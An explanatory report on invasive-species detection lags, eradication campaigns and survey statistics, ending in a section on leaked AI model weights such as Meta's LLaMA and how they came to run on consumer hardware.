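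Engineered canola, an oilseed crop, has also lasted outside fields. *Persistence of genetically engineered canola populations in the U.S.* (Travers, Bishop and Sagers, 2024) reports that surveys of North Dakota's roadsides found it in both 2010 and 2021, although regulators had assumed that escaped populations would be short-lived. However, trucks can spill fresh seed at every harvest, so some of these populations might disappear if farmers stopped growing the crop.

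In Brazil, zebrafish engineered to glow for the aquarium trade escaped from production ponds. *Challenges for the Post-Market Environmental Monitoring in the European Union* cites them as proof that engineered fish can establish themselves in suitable habitat. Zebrafish come from South Asia, and warm Brazilian streams should suit them whether or not they glow. Their colour may even be a handicap if it makes them easier for predators to see, though albino clawed frogs have established populations despite a similar disadvantage.

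## How does late detection reduce the chance of removal?

Late detection makes removal harder mainly because the invaded area grows out of proportion to the delay. If a population spreads outward at a steady speed, waiting twice as long means searching four times the area. But early detection helps only if someone acts on it. In 1984, staff at Monaco's aquarium knew of a square metre of non-native seaweed in the sea below and left it alone. In 2000, Californians found about a thousand times as much, began killing it within 17 days, and eradicated it.

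### Three delays that people confuse

An invader's "lag phase" can refer to the time before anyone noticed it (a detection lag), the time before anyone acted (a response lag), or years when the population stayed small before expanding (a growth lag). A growth lag extends the time available for eradication, while the other two use it up. The 2 to 25 years that clawed frogs went unnoticed were detection lags, during which the frogs may have been multiplying.

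Growth at a constant rate can also look like a growth lag. A population of ten animals that doubles every two years reaches 320 after ten years and about 10,000 after twenty. Someone who first notices the animals in the second decade will think the population has exploded. *Population growth lags in introduced species* (Kelly, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2021) calls this an inherent lag and distinguishes it from a prolonged lag, in which a population grows more slowly than its breeding rate would allow.

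One study found prolonged lags before rapid growth in 17 of 36 populations of introduced deer, sheep and other hoofed mammals. The true number is probably lower, because most of the underlying studies had only two counts, which can't distinguish a long quiet period followed by rapid growth from slow growth throughout. Reindeer on St Matthew Island, Alaska, had no prolonged lag. They increased from 29 to 6,000 in 19 years, doubling every 2.5 years, which is almost as fast as reindeer can multiply.

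### Why some populations stay small at first

A new population may stay small until conditions change. Kelly and colleagues give the example of the heath banksia, a fire-adapted shrub that stayed scarce in South Africa for over 40 years until several fires let it multiply. *Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* lists other proposed causes of such delays, including the late arrival of a species the plant depends on, the time the plant needs to adapt, and Allee effects, in which individuals survive or reproduce less well when the population is small.

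The population may also have started in a place that didn't suit it. In *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*, Robeck, Essl and colleagues used dated specimens of dried plants to reconstruct 5,711 invasions, each of one species in one region. They found a lag before rapid spread in 35 per cent of them, lasting 40 years on average. The longest, 320 years, was for the sycamore in Britain. In 81 per cent of the 553 cases with enough data, the plants occupied a significantly different climate after the lag than during it.

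This suggests that many plants began spreading quickly once they reached a climate that suited them better. But a plant that spreads for any reason will reach new climates, so Robeck and colleagues split the histories of plants without a lag into an earlier and a later part. They found smaller changes in climate between the two parts than in plants with a lag, which supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

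Managers can't count on a growth lag. Of the 1,292 plant species that had naturalised in more than one region, 58 per cent had a lag in some regions but not in others, so the species alone is a poor guide to whether a lag will occur. *Pest risk assessment of Leucinodes orbonalis for the European Union*, an official forecast for a moth that attacks aubergines, estimates a lag of 34.5 years if the moth establishes in the EU, but gives a range of 4.8 to 92.2 years.

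### How collectors can create a lag

Some lags exist only in the records. Suppose one species always makes up 1 per cent of the alien plants in a region, and botanists collect 100 alien specimens a year until 1950 and 1,000 a year afterwards. They will collect one specimen of that species a year until 1950 and ten a year afterwards, so a lag will seem to have ended in 1950.

To correct for uneven sampling, Robeck and colleagues included in their model the total number of alien specimens collected each year. This would not correct for botanists ignoring a particular plant and later becoming interested in it, and the researchers accept that uneven sampling may still explain some of their results.

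Older estimates are less reliable. One put the average delay between introduction and spread in Europe at 170 years for trees and 131 for shrubs. Researchers inferred these delays by comparing when plants appeared on planting lists with when they appeared in published surveys of wild plants, which could be decades apart. Experimental plantings in Hawaii, where the planting dates were known, suggested much shorter delays.

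### What each year of delay costs

The clawed frogs in western France spread by about 1.2 kilometres a year. A population spreading at that speed from a single point occupies a circle of about 18 square kilometres after 2 years and about 2,800 after 25, roughly 156 times as much.

The calculation assumes that the population starts spreading at once, moves equally fast in every direction and never meets a coast or unsuitable land. A ten-year growth lag would reduce the area after 25 years to about 1,000 square kilometres.

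Each further year of delay also adds more land to the invaded area than the year before. Waiting from year 2 to year 3 adds 23 square kilometres, while waiting from year 25 to year 26 adds 231. Suppose a team can clear 100 square kilometres a year, working inwards from the edge, and nothing returns to the cleared land. The team can shrink the population only if it starts within about 11 years of the escape, because after that the population spreads over more land each year than the team can clear.

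Long-distance jumps make the problem much worse. The last column of the table assumes that one jump a year starts a new colony, which then spreads at the same speed. It leaves out any overlap between colonies and any jumps from the new colonies.

| Years since escape | Area, no jumps (km²) | Area, one jump a year (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 23 |
| 5 | 110 | 250 |
| 10 | 450 | 1,700 |
| 25 | 2,800 | 25,000 |

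If the organism makes jumps as it spreads, the area it occupies after 25 years is about 1,100 times the area after two. Searchers would also have to find 24 extra colonies, any of which could recolonise the rest if missed.

### The spongy moth in Massachusetts

All three delays probably helped the spongy moth, whose caterpillars strip the leaves from hardwood trees. Étienne Trouvelot, an amateur entomologist, brought it to Medford, Massachusetts, in the late 1860s, hoping to breed a hardier silk-producing insect. Some escaped from his home. He reportedly told other entomologists, but nobody tried to remove them.

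The moth took about 20 years to spread 500 metres, according to a study cited in *Spotlight on the invasion of a carabid beetle on an oceanic island*. A circle of that radius covers only 0.8 square kilometres, which suggests that eradication remained feasible for an unusually long time. Females of this strain can't fly, which helps explain the slow start.

That lag probably seemed longer than it was because nobody was looking for the moth. After the first outbreak in 1889, state inspectors searched the surrounding area for two years and found the moth in about thirty towns and cities. It could hardly have travelled so far in that time, so it must already have been spreading unnoticed, perhaps as eggs on carts and timber.

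Massachusetts began a campaign against the moths in 1890. Workers destroyed egg masses by hand and sprayed trees with arsenic compounds, and within a decade the moths were scarce. The legislature stopped the funding in 1900. The moths multiplied again and had spread much further by the time the state resumed work in 1905. A few more years of funding might have eliminated them, but the workers had no reliable way to find the last moths.

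Later efforts aimed to hold the moth back. In 1923 officials set up a barrier zone of about 27,000 square kilometres between Canada and Long Island, but it had failed by 1939. Since about 2000 a federal and state programme called Slow the Spread has hung traps baited with the female's scent in a band ahead of the front. When the traps reveal an isolated colony, managers treat it, often by spreading so much artificial scent that males can't find females. This deliberately strengthens the Allee effect. The programme focuses on colonies that form when the moth jumps ahead of the front, because they are cheap to remove while they are small. It is generally credited with cutting the moth's speed by more than half.

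### A square metre of seaweed at Monaco

*Caulerpa taxifolia* is a tropical seaweed that can regrow from broken fragments. The Oceanographic Museum of Monaco used it to decorate its tanks, and in 1984 an employee saw it growing in the sea below the building. The patch covered one square metre, according to Vaugelas et al. (1999). Meinesz and Hesse say in *Introduction et invasion de l'algue tropicale Caulerpa taxifolia en Méditerranée nord-occidentale* that it could have been eradicated at the start, but that museum staff expected it to die in its first winter. Dutch oyster growers had also relied on cold water to stop a species from spreading.

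The seaweed survived winter temperatures of 11 to 13°C. Outside biologists first heard about it in 1989, by which time it had formed a dense carpet at depths of 5 to 35 metres. In the summer of 1990, divers reported it 3 kilometres east of Monaco and 150 kilometres to the west, near Toulon. Meinesz and Hesse concluded that removing it by hand was no longer practical.

At Monaco, the seaweed grew from one square metre in 1984 to more than a hectare in 1990, so its area multiplied by at least 4.6 a year on average. Zientzia.eus' *Advance the Caulerpa Taxifolia* gives Mediterranean totals of 3 hectares at the end of 1990, 30 a year later and 427 at the end of 1992, which are tenfold and fourteenfold increases. Some of this acceleration was probably real, because boat anchors were carrying fragments to new harbours, but many more divers were also looking for the seaweed by then. By the end of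 2000, it had colonised about 131 square kilometres of seabed in 103 separate areas.

Pulling up the first patch might not have been enough, because the museum was probably still discharging fragments or spores with its tank water. Staff would also have had to treat the outflow. Removal did work elsewhere on the coast, at least locally. *Monitoring and control of invasive Chlorobionta Caulerpa taxifolia* reports that Port-Cros National Park began searching its waters in 1992, found its first colony in 1994 and destroyed it immediately.

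The seaweed then declined by itself, even though people had missed their chance to eradicate it. *A tale of two invaders* (Montefalcone, Morri and colleagues, 2015) reports that on the Ligurian coast of Italy it fell from about 8,600 hectares in the late 1990s to no more than 150 by 2009–2013. Nobody could safely have relied on this collapse, because a related seaweed, *Caulerpa cylindracea*, was still spreading along the same coast and had reached about 12,500 hectares.

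### The same seaweed in California

On 12 June 2000, divers surveying seagrass for a power plant found *Caulerpa taxifolia* in Agua Hedionda Lagoon, north of San Diego. It covered about 1,000 square metres of the 150-hectare lagoon. On 29 June, divers began covering the plants with black plastic sheets, sealing the edges with bags of gravel and putting chlorine underneath, as Anderson describes in *California's reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia*. A few weeks later, people found a second infestation in Huntington Harbour, and divers treated that too.

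California was only partly prepared. The United States had listed the seaweed as a noxious weed in 1999 because it had spread in the Mediterranean, and Anderson thinks this awareness saved weeks or months. But there was no response team or emergency fund. An official at the regional water board obtained $100,000 almost immediately by treating the seaweed like an oil spill, and the power company also contributed. The work then cost about $1.2 million a year.

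Divers found no new plants after 2002, but proving that none were left took much longer. To test the search, managers hid plastic fronds on the lagoon floor, and divers found between 30 and 80 per cent of them on each pass. If passes are independent, a 99 per cent chance of finding a given plant requires three passes at the 80 per cent rate and 13 at the 30 per cent rate. In July 2006 officials announced that they had eradicated both infestations, according to the California Water Boards. NEMESIS's *Species Regional Summary*, an entry in a database of marine invaders, puts the total cost at $7.6 million.

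Speed was not the only reason California succeeded. The Californian seaweed grew in enclosed water, including two ponds of 1.2 hectares each at Huntington Harbour, whereas the Monaco patch was on an open coast. NEMESIS describes extensive spread along California's open coast as unlikely, so the danger may also have been smaller. California banned the seaweed and eight of its relatives in 2001, which should have reduced the risk of new releases from aquariums. Even with these advantages, six of the eleven experts who reviewed the programme gave it less than a 50 per cent chance of success.

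The comparison is still good evidence that a delayed response can cancel the advantage of early detection. The Monaco patch was a thousandth of the size of the one at Agua Hedionda, and a diver could probably have pulled it up in an afternoon.

### What surveillance can detect now

People found the seaweed in both seas partly by luck. Environmental DNA, which surveyors also used to look for clawed frogs in Flanders, allows a more systematic search. *eDNA-Based Early Detection Illustrates Rapid Spread of the Non-Native Golden Mussel* reports that DNA revealed the mussel in Beijing several years before surveyors found adults at the same sites. *Development of a Tetraplex Digital PCR Assay* cites an environmental DNA detection rate above 91 per cent for Burmese pythons in Florida, compared with less than 5 per cent for people looking for the snakes.

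According to *Properties and Limitations of eDNA Substrates for Terrestrial Animal Monitoring*, a 2026 review, DNA tests for very sparse animals such as pythons can be unreliable, particularly when people sample soil from a wide area. This is a serious weakness for early detection because a newly escaped population is usually sparse.

DNA tests for seaweeds have had mixed results. *Navigating uncertainty in environmental DNA detection of a nuisance marine macroalga* tested seawater for a red seaweed that smothers Hawaiian reefs. The chance of detecting it at occupied sites was at least 92 per cent when several repeat tests of a sample were positive. The false-positive rate was at most 3 per cent, and the false-negative rate was about 11 per cent. But *Dive surveys and eDNA detect contrasting macroalgal community composition in Nova Scotia* found that DNA tests often missed even abundant seaweeds,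 and it warns that taking more samples can produce more false positives.

As with import screening, even a test with a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms when the target is rare. If managers tested 1,000 bays, 10 of which contained the seaweed, a test with the Hawaiian error rates would produce about 9 true alarms and 30 false ones. Retesting those 39 bays would leave about 8 true alarms and 1 false one if the errors were independent. But laboratory contamination could cause the same false alarm twice, so divers should check a bay before it is treated with chlorine.

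Some invaders have no working test. *Caulerpa prolifera*, a relative of the Monaco seaweed, was found in California's Newport Bay in 2021 and San Diego Bay in 2023, and Dawson (2024) reports that environmental DNA tests could not yet detect it. Divers were still finding small patches in San Diego Bay after an estimated $3 million of work there, according to San Diego Coastkeeper's *Invasive Seaweed Species Threatens San Diego Bay*.

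Forecasts can at least help divers decide where to look. The California Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Report Sightings of Caulerpa* notes that risk modelling in 2006 put China Cove, the part of Newport Bay where the 2021 outbreak appeared, in the highest risk category.

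## What separated successful eradications from failed ones?

Eradication campaigns succeeded most often when the invaded area was small and people had a reliable way to find the last survivors. Starting quickly probably helps, mainly because it keeps the area small, but the statistical evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. Even a late campaign can succeed, as when British trappers eradicated the coypu about half a century after it escaped from fur farms.

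### What a campaign has to achieve

Trappers have to remove animals faster than the survivors can replace them. If a population doubles every year, they must remove more than half of it each year to make it shrink, and removing only slightly more than half shrinks it too slowly to be of much use. If such a population starts at 5,000 animals, removing 60 per cent after each breeding season would take 39 years to bring the number below one, while removing 90 per cent would take six.

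Trappers also have to be able to reach every animal. If 50 of the 5,000 live where nobody can set a trap, they can restore the whole population in under seven years. Access to land is often as important as the traps. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Decades-long Partnership Eradicates Destructive Nutria Rodents from Maryland* (2022) reports that half of the 14,000 nutria (the American name for coypus) removed in that campaign came from private land. More than 700 landowners took part.

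The last animals are the most expensive to catch. If the catch falls in proportion to the population, a trapper who catches ten a day when there are 5,000 will catch about one every ten days when there are 50. By then the damage has mostly stopped, and it is tempting to cut the budget, as Massachusetts did with the spongy moth. A campaign therefore needs a way to detect animals when they are scarce, and enough money and legal authority to continue after most people have stopped noticing the problem.

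Finally, no new animals can keep arriving. Netting every farmed salmon in a river achieves little if the farm's pens are still leaking.

An Allee effect may eliminate the last few animals, as it seems to have done with the mink in East Anglia, but managers can't count on one. Pluess and colleagues, who studied eradication campaigns, cite research suggesting that strong Allee effects are rare in many groups of animals.

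### Comparing hundreds of campaigns

*When are eradication campaigns successful* (Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, 2012) analysed 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. It tested four factors that experts often consider important: how soon the campaign began, how widely the organism had spread, how well prepared the authorities were, and whether the campaign was on an island. Only the extent of the spread had a statistically clear effect.

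The same group then expanded the collection to 173 campaigns and considered 29 factors in *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012). This time they used classification trees, which repeatedly divide the campaigns with yes-or-no questions to separate successes from failures, and combined many small trees to estimate the effect of each factor with the others averaged out. Campaigns that began within about four years of the organism's arrival or detection were more likely to succeed. Once an invasion had lasted 50 years or more, further delay made no difference.

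Habitat mattered too. About 92 per cent of campaigns in greenhouses succeeded, probably because greenhouses are enclosed and their owners have a financial reason to end the infestation.

The largest of the three studies, *Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2013), covers 672 programmes from 91 countries, all against arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders. Programmes were less likely to succeed over larger areas, but ease of detection had a much stronger effect. The odds of success were about eight times higher for species that were easy to detect, usually with a sensitive trap, such as one baited with the insect's own scent.

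Eradication succeeded in about 86 per cent of completed programmes against moths and butterflies and 87 per cent of those against flies, compared with 59 per cent for beetles. Insects that feed inside wood were especially hard to eradicate. In the first collection, Pluess and colleagues recorded success in all three campaigns against the Colorado beetle, which feeds openly on potato leaves, but in only one of ten against the Asian longhorned beetle, whose larvae live inside trees.

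The overall success rates are hard to compare because the researchers treated unfinished campaigns differently:

| Campaigns | Targets | Success rate | Unfinished campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 136 | Invertebrates, plants and plant diseases | 49% | Counted as failures |
| 173 | Invertebrates, plants and plant diseases | 51% | Counted as failures |
| 672 | Arthropods | 78% | Left out |

Tobin and colleagues recorded 395 successes, 110 failures and 167 programmes that were still running or had an unknown outcome. Counting those 167 as failures would lower the success rate from 78 to 59 per cent, so much of the apparent advantage of the arthropod programmes comes from excluding them. None of the three studies covers vertebrates, so they are only indirect evidence about escaped frogs or mink.

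### Why a slow start can look harmless

If delay causes failure by letting an infestation grow, a statistical model that already includes the infestation's size may find no further effect of delay. Suppose that 80 per cent of campaigns against small infestations succeed and 30 per cent of those against large ones, however soon they start. Quick campaigns mostly face small infestations and slow ones mostly face large ones:

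| Start | Small infestations eradicated | Large infestations eradicated | All infestations eradicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 64 of 80 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Slow | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |

A slow start reduces the overall success rate from 70 to 40 per cent because it leaves more large infestations to deal with. Speed makes no difference among infestations of the same size, so a manager who looked only at the separate columns could wrongly conclude that there was no hurry.

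Infestation size probably isn't the whole reason the first study didn't find an effect of delay, though this is a popular way to reconcile the study with common sense. Pluess and colleagues also tested a model with reaction time as its only factor, and it did no better than a model with no factors. Size can't have masked the effect of delay in that model, because the model didn't include size.

The way they measured delay may be part of the problem. They counted from the organism's arrival when they knew the date, and otherwise from the first record. If a beetle spread unseen for ten years and officials attacked it within a month of the first record, the delay could therefore count as one month. Also, 74 per cent of the campaigns started within a year, which left few slow ones for comparison.

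The results were also too imprecise to show that delay is harmless. An increase of one standard deviation in the extent of the infestation cut the odds of success by about 43 per cent. The same increase in delay cut them by about 16 per cent, but the uncertainty ranged from a 43 per cent cut to a 26 per cent rise, so delay could have mattered as much as extent or not at all.

The second study gives better evidence that speed matters. Pluess and colleagues found that 67 per cent of campaigns succeeded where the infested area was below 4,905 hectares (about 49 square kilometres) and 33 per cent where it was larger. Among the larger infestations, 47 per cent of campaigns that began within 11 months of detection succeeded, compared with 15 per cent of those that began later.

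Some of that threefold difference may still be due to area. Infestations "larger than 4,905 hectares" range from a single district to half a continent, and the late campaigns may have faced the biggest ones. The thresholds of 11 months and 4,905 hectares are also approximate, and eradication does not suddenly become impossible at either one. On campaigns held back for testing, this tree correctly classified about two-thirds of both successes and failures.

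### Campaigns that nobody tried

All three studies include only infestations that somebody tried to eradicate. Officials don't choose these at random, and their choices can hide the effects the researchers were looking for.

Suppose officials discover 100 infestations late. Eighty have spread across open country, so nobody tries to remove them. The other 20 are confined to isolated valleys, and officials eradicate 12. The recorded success rate for late campaigns is 60 per cent, although only 12 of the 100 infestations were eradicated. Similarly, if officials attack a large infestation only when they have an unusually good method, the records will understate how much harder it is to clear large areas.

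Researchers also disagree about which results go unreported. Tobin and colleagues think successes are almost certainly over-represented because people are reluctant to publicise failures. Pluess and colleagues cite the ecologist Daniel Simberloff, who argues the opposite, that failures get the publicity and successes often go unnoticed. Both could be right, since an expensive national failure makes the news while a small one may never be reported. The direction of the overall bias is therefore uncertain.

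The studies provide the least evidence about money and cooperation, which many managers consider decisive. Pluess and colleagues found cost estimates for fewer than half of their 173 campaigns and thought them too unreliable to use. They also asked participants how well the parties had coordinated. Of 148 replies, 120 said coordination worked well and only one said there had been none, although about half of the campaigns in the collection had failed. Either poor coordination rarely causes failure, or participants don't judge their own coordination accurately.

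In the 141 programmes for which Tobin and colleagues had costs, failures cost about as much as successes over areas of the same size. Money may still matter, because a difficult campaign may cost more and fail anyway, and a failing one may run up costs for years.

### Area, labour and cost

Eradication success fell most steeply with area among weeds. Rejmánek and Pitcairn (2002) examined 53 infestations that California's agriculture department had tried to eradicate. The department usually succeeded where the weed covered less than one hectare. It eradicated about a third of the infestations between 1 and 100 hectares and a quarter of those between 100 and 1,000. Costs rose steeply with area, and Rejmánek and Pitcairn concluded that eradication was very unlikely above 1,000 hectares with realistic funding.

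Area mattered much less in the arthropod programmes. Tobin and colleagues found that the odds of success fell by a factor of only about 1.3 for each tenfold increase in area. If a programme covering one square kilometre had an 80 per cent chance of success, one covering 1,000 square kilometres would still have about 65 per cent. Their equation for cost, in millions of 2005 US dollars, is log₁₀(cost) = −0.254 + 0.416 × log₁₀(area in square kilometres), which gives these figures:

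| Area (km²) | Estimated cost | Cost per km² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.56 million | $560,000 |
| 10 | $1.5 million | $150,000 |
| 100 | $3.8 million | $38,000 |
| 1,000 | $9.9 million | $9,900 |

Each tenfold increase in area therefore multiplied the cost by about 2.6. Costs still varied widely between programmes covering similar areas, since area accounted for only about half of the variation.

Large weed infestations are probably harder to eradicate than large insect infestations because they take more labour. Someone has to walk over every part of a weed infestation, and then return for years because seeds survive in the soil. Male moths fly to scented traps, and an aircraft can spray a whole valley in a morning. Californian weed managers failed at 1,000 hectares, or 10 square kilometres, which is a fairly ordinary size for an insect programme. Some of the difference could also come from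 selection, since officials may attempt to eradicate large insect infestations only when they have such tools.

Pluess and colleagues cite eradication success rates of 95 per cent for Norway rats and 81 per cent for house mice on islands, but only 13 per cent (4 of 30 projects) for weeds in the Galápagos. Poison bait can reach every rat on an island in a few weeks, and the sea keeps others from replacing them, but isolation doesn't stop weeds from growing back from seeds already in the soil.

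Newer datasets are larger but no easier to interpret. By 2022 a database of island eradications contained more than 1,550 attempts, of which 1,081 had succeeded. In June 2026 the European Environment Agency published results for more than 300 rapid eradication actions that EU countries took between 2019 and 2024, and counted 188 of them (60 per cent) as successful. But the 188 include "partial" eradications, in which some of the animals or plants remain, and "temporary" ones, after which the species came back. The proportion that removed a population for good must be lower, though the briefing doesn't give that figure.

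### Coypus in Britain

Fur farmers brought coypus to Britain in about 1929, and within a few years escaped animals were living in the wild. They became most numerous in the marshes and rivers of East Anglia, where they ate crops and burrowed into riverbanks. A trapping campaign between 1962 and 1965, helped by the severe winter of 1962–63, greatly reduced their numbers but didn't eliminate them. The survivors multiplied during the mild winters of the 1970s.

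In 1981 the authorities tried again to eradicate the coypu, with 24 trappers and a ten-year limit. Success would put the trappers out of work, so the organisers promised them a large bonus for finishing on time. The trappers caught the last animals within the limit, and officials announced the eradication in January 1989.

The campaign covered very roughly 17,000 square kilometres, about 350 times the 4,905-hectare threshold in the second study. It could succeed because the other conditions were unusually good. Coypus readily enter cage traps, cold winters kill many of them, the sea kept others from walking in, and no more were escaping from fur farms.

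Starting late still meant that farmers in East Anglia had to put up with coypus for fifty years after muskrats were gone. Both species escaped from British fur farms at about the same time, but the government began trapping muskrats in the early 1930s and had eradicated them by the end of that decade.

### The bullfrog in the Ebro Delta

*España erradica la rana toro invasora* (Sandra M.G., July 2026) reported that Spain had eradicated the American bullfrog. This was a quick response to one new population. According to the article, people first detected the frogs in Catalonia's Ebro Delta in 2018, and an eradication campaign there succeeded in 2023.

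According to *Environmental DNA Assay for the Detection of the American Bullfrog*, the delta was the only place in the Iberian Peninsula where the species was known to have bred. A successful local campaign would therefore remove Spain's only known breeding population.

The article attributes the claim to the European Environment Agency, but the agency's briefing gives totals for the whole EU and doesn't mention Spain or the bullfrog. The agency's national figures come from government reports, according to the Biodiversity Information System for Europe's *Invasive alien species*, so the claim probably rests on what Spain reported rather than on an independent check. The Institució Catalana d'Història Natural (2025) lists the bullfrog as alien but not established, which is consistent with eradication but also with a species that turns up occasionally without breeding.

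The response began almost immediately. Staff found more than 900 tadpoles in July and August 2018, according to Canal 21 Ebre's *La granota toro, una espècie invasora a un pas de desaparèixer*. They put up more than six kilometres of fencing around the infested wetlands and made the water salty, a condition bullfrogs tolerate poorly.

A year later the campaign seemed to have worked. Ebre Digital's *Atenció, la granota toro a un pas de l'erradicació* (2019) reported that more than 400 surveys that year had found no trace of the frogs, and that every test for their DNA in the water was negative. But in July 2020 a farmer noticed a very large dead frog, and tests confirmed it was a bullfrog, according to the Govern de Catalunya's *La granota toro es torna a veure al Parc Natural del Delta* (2020). Researchers also captured two bullfrogs in the delta that year.

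### How many clean surveys are enough?

A survey may find no animals because none remain or because the searchers missed them. Managers' confidence that an eradication succeeded should depend on how likely survivors were before the survey and how often such a survey would detect them if they were there.

Suppose there is an even chance that some animals survive, and that each survey detects survivors half the time. If there are survivors, four surveys will all miss them with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. After four surveys that find nothing, the probability that there are survivors is 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 1), or about 6 per cent. In general, if q is the initial probability that there are survivors and d is the chance that one survey detects them if they are present, the probability that there are survivors after n surveys that find nothing is q(1 − d)ⁿ / [q(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − q].

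The starting probability makes a large difference. This table keeps the detection rate at 50 per cent:

| Clean surveys | Chance of presence, starting at 50% | Chance of presence, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 82% |
| 2 | 20% | 69% |
| 4 | 6% | 36% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 3% |

The formula assumes that the surveys are independent and produce no false positives. Independence is the harder condition to meet. If each of the 400 surveys in the Ebro Delta had independently had just a 1 per cent chance of detecting a surviving frog, the chance of all of them missing it would have been less than 2 per cent. People probably kept searching places where there were no longer any frogs, and repeating a survey there adds almost no information. Someone could also have released another bullfrog after the surveys.

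Many programmes use a waiting period instead. The common rule is two years without a sighting for animals and three to five years for weeds. Tobin and colleagues generally accepted an insect eradication after two or three generations without a detection. The bullfrog reappeared after two years without a sign, so a programme following the two-year rule would have come very close to declaring success too early.

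A better rule is to compare the cost of another survey with the expected cost of stopping too early. Suppose there is a 6 per cent chance that survivors remain, and restarting the campaign later would cost $10 million. A survey with a 50 per cent detection rate has about a 3 per cent chance of finding them, so it is worth up to about $300,000 if finding them now would avoid that whole cost. Harm to wildlife is harder to price, but including it would justify more surveys.

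### Nutria on the Delmarva Peninsula

Managers applied this reasoning over a large area on the Delmarva Peninsula, on the eastern side of Chesapeake Bay in the United States. People introduced nutria there in the 1940s for their fur, and the animals ate the roots and stems that hold the marshes together. A systematic campaign began in 2002, and trappers caught the last known animal in May 2015.

The project's staff thought this animal was almost certainly not the last. Modellers therefore started with a 1 per cent probability that nutria were gone, and raised it as further searches found nothing. They divided the peninsula into squares 100 metres across and judged how likely a survivor was to live in each. They then calculated how often the searches would have detected it, based on where people had looked and how far nutria move.

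Dogs trained to find nutria droppings were much better searchers than people. Staff estimated that a dog had a 16 to 95 per cent chance of detecting an animal, compared with 2 to 34 per cent for a person, depending on how thoroughly the search covered the animal's home range. The modellers also included sightings by the public. They assumed only a 3 per cent chance per year that someone would notice and report nutria breeding in a particular square, but the public covered far more of the peninsula than the dogs could.

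Time also helped, because undetected survivors would breed and become easier to find. The model accounted for this conservatively, with survivors spreading into only one more square a year in each of the peninsula's four zones.

By the end of 2020, after more than five years without detecting a nutria, the estimated probability of eradication was only 75 per cent (uncertainty range 30 to 93 per cent). The modellers forecast that it would reach their target of 95 per cent by June 2022 if continued searches found none. Without reports from the public, reaching the target would have taken about six months longer.

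The 75 per cent figure depends heavily on the staff's pessimistic starting estimate of 1 per cent. Moving from 1 to 75 per cent implies that the searches would have missed surviving nutria only about once in 300 times. If the modellers had started with even odds, the same searches would have put the chance that any nutria remained below 1 per cent. The starting estimate seems reasonable, because catching an animal is evidence that there are others, but it came from expert judgement, as did several of the detection rates.

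The chance of having missed survivors somewhere grows with the number of zones. If managers cleared ten separate zones and were 95 per cent sure of each, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one contained survivors. For that reason the Delmarva programme kept some surveillance going in zones it had already cleared.

Officials declared Maryland free of nutria in September 2022, seven years after the last capture. The modellers had treated the risk of reinvasion as almost zero, because Chesapeake Bay lies to the west and the winters to the north are nearly too cold for nutria to survive. But biologists had detected nutria in Tidewater Virginia in 2021, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service warned that these could reinvade the peninsula if left uncontrolled. The Maryland project has since funded and trained biologists to remove them.

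## What happened when AI model weights were leaked?

Weights leaked from NovelAI in 2022, Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. In each case, strangers were sharing the files within days, and the developer never managed to withdraw them. None of these leaks involved current weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. OpenAI and Anthropic both had security incidents in October 2026, but OpenAI said it had no sign that its weights had been taken, and Anthropic said nobody had accessed its weights.

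### A week from approval to torrent

Meta's LLaMA was a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, which are the learned numbers that make up a model's weights. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that on 24 February 2023 Meta invited researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations to apply for access. Applicants had to accept a licence that banned commercial use. Meta said it would decide case by case, but Reddit users cited in The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA leak* said the company asked few questions.

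Someone calling themselves "llamanon" then posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to about 9.45 pm in India on Thursday 2 March, while CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates it to Friday. Time zones can't explain the difference, because it was still Thursday morning in the United States. The weights were public six or seven days after Meta opened applications.

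The link led to a torrent, in which people who download a file also share pieces of it with each other. Once many people have the whole file, there is no central server to shut down. Somebody also proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, saying it would save bandwidth.

A leak was likely even if Meta had chosen the recipients fairly carefully, because any one of them could share the files. If each had a 1 in 500 chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent with 50 recipients and 86 per cent with 1,000.

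The leaker apparently left a unique identifying code in the files, which Analytics India Magazine describes as a way to track down leakers. Such a code might deter future leakers, but it has no effect on copies other people already have.

### From data centres to laptops

By the weekend, one to three days after the post, people were running LLaMA on their own computers. They did it by storing each parameter less precisely. The memory a model needs is roughly its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each one, plus some working space:

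| Parameters | 4 bytes each | 2 bytes each | 1 byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 28 GB | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 13 billion | 52 GB | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33 billion | 132 GB | 66 GB | 33 GB | 16.5 GB |
| 65 billion | 260 GB | 130 GB | 65 GB | 32.5 GB |

Analytics India Magazine says the smallest model needed "close to 30 GB" at first, which matches the first cell. With rounded parameters, the model ran on a single RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card. One researcher ran it on an ordinary processor at several words a second. Rounding makes a model slightly less accurate, but this one was evidently still usable.

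*Runaway LLaMA* reports that one user ran the largest version on a single A100, a data-centre chip with up to 80 GB of memory. The computer scientist Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop with 64 GB. At the time, The Decoder thought the hardware for the largest models was still too expensive for hobbyists. But by the table's arithmetic, the largest LLaMA would have fitted on Willison's laptop if stored at half a byte per parameter.

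A much bigger model would be harder to run at home. By the same arithmetic, one with a trillion parameters would need about 500 GB even at half a byte per parameter.

### Takedowns and modified versions

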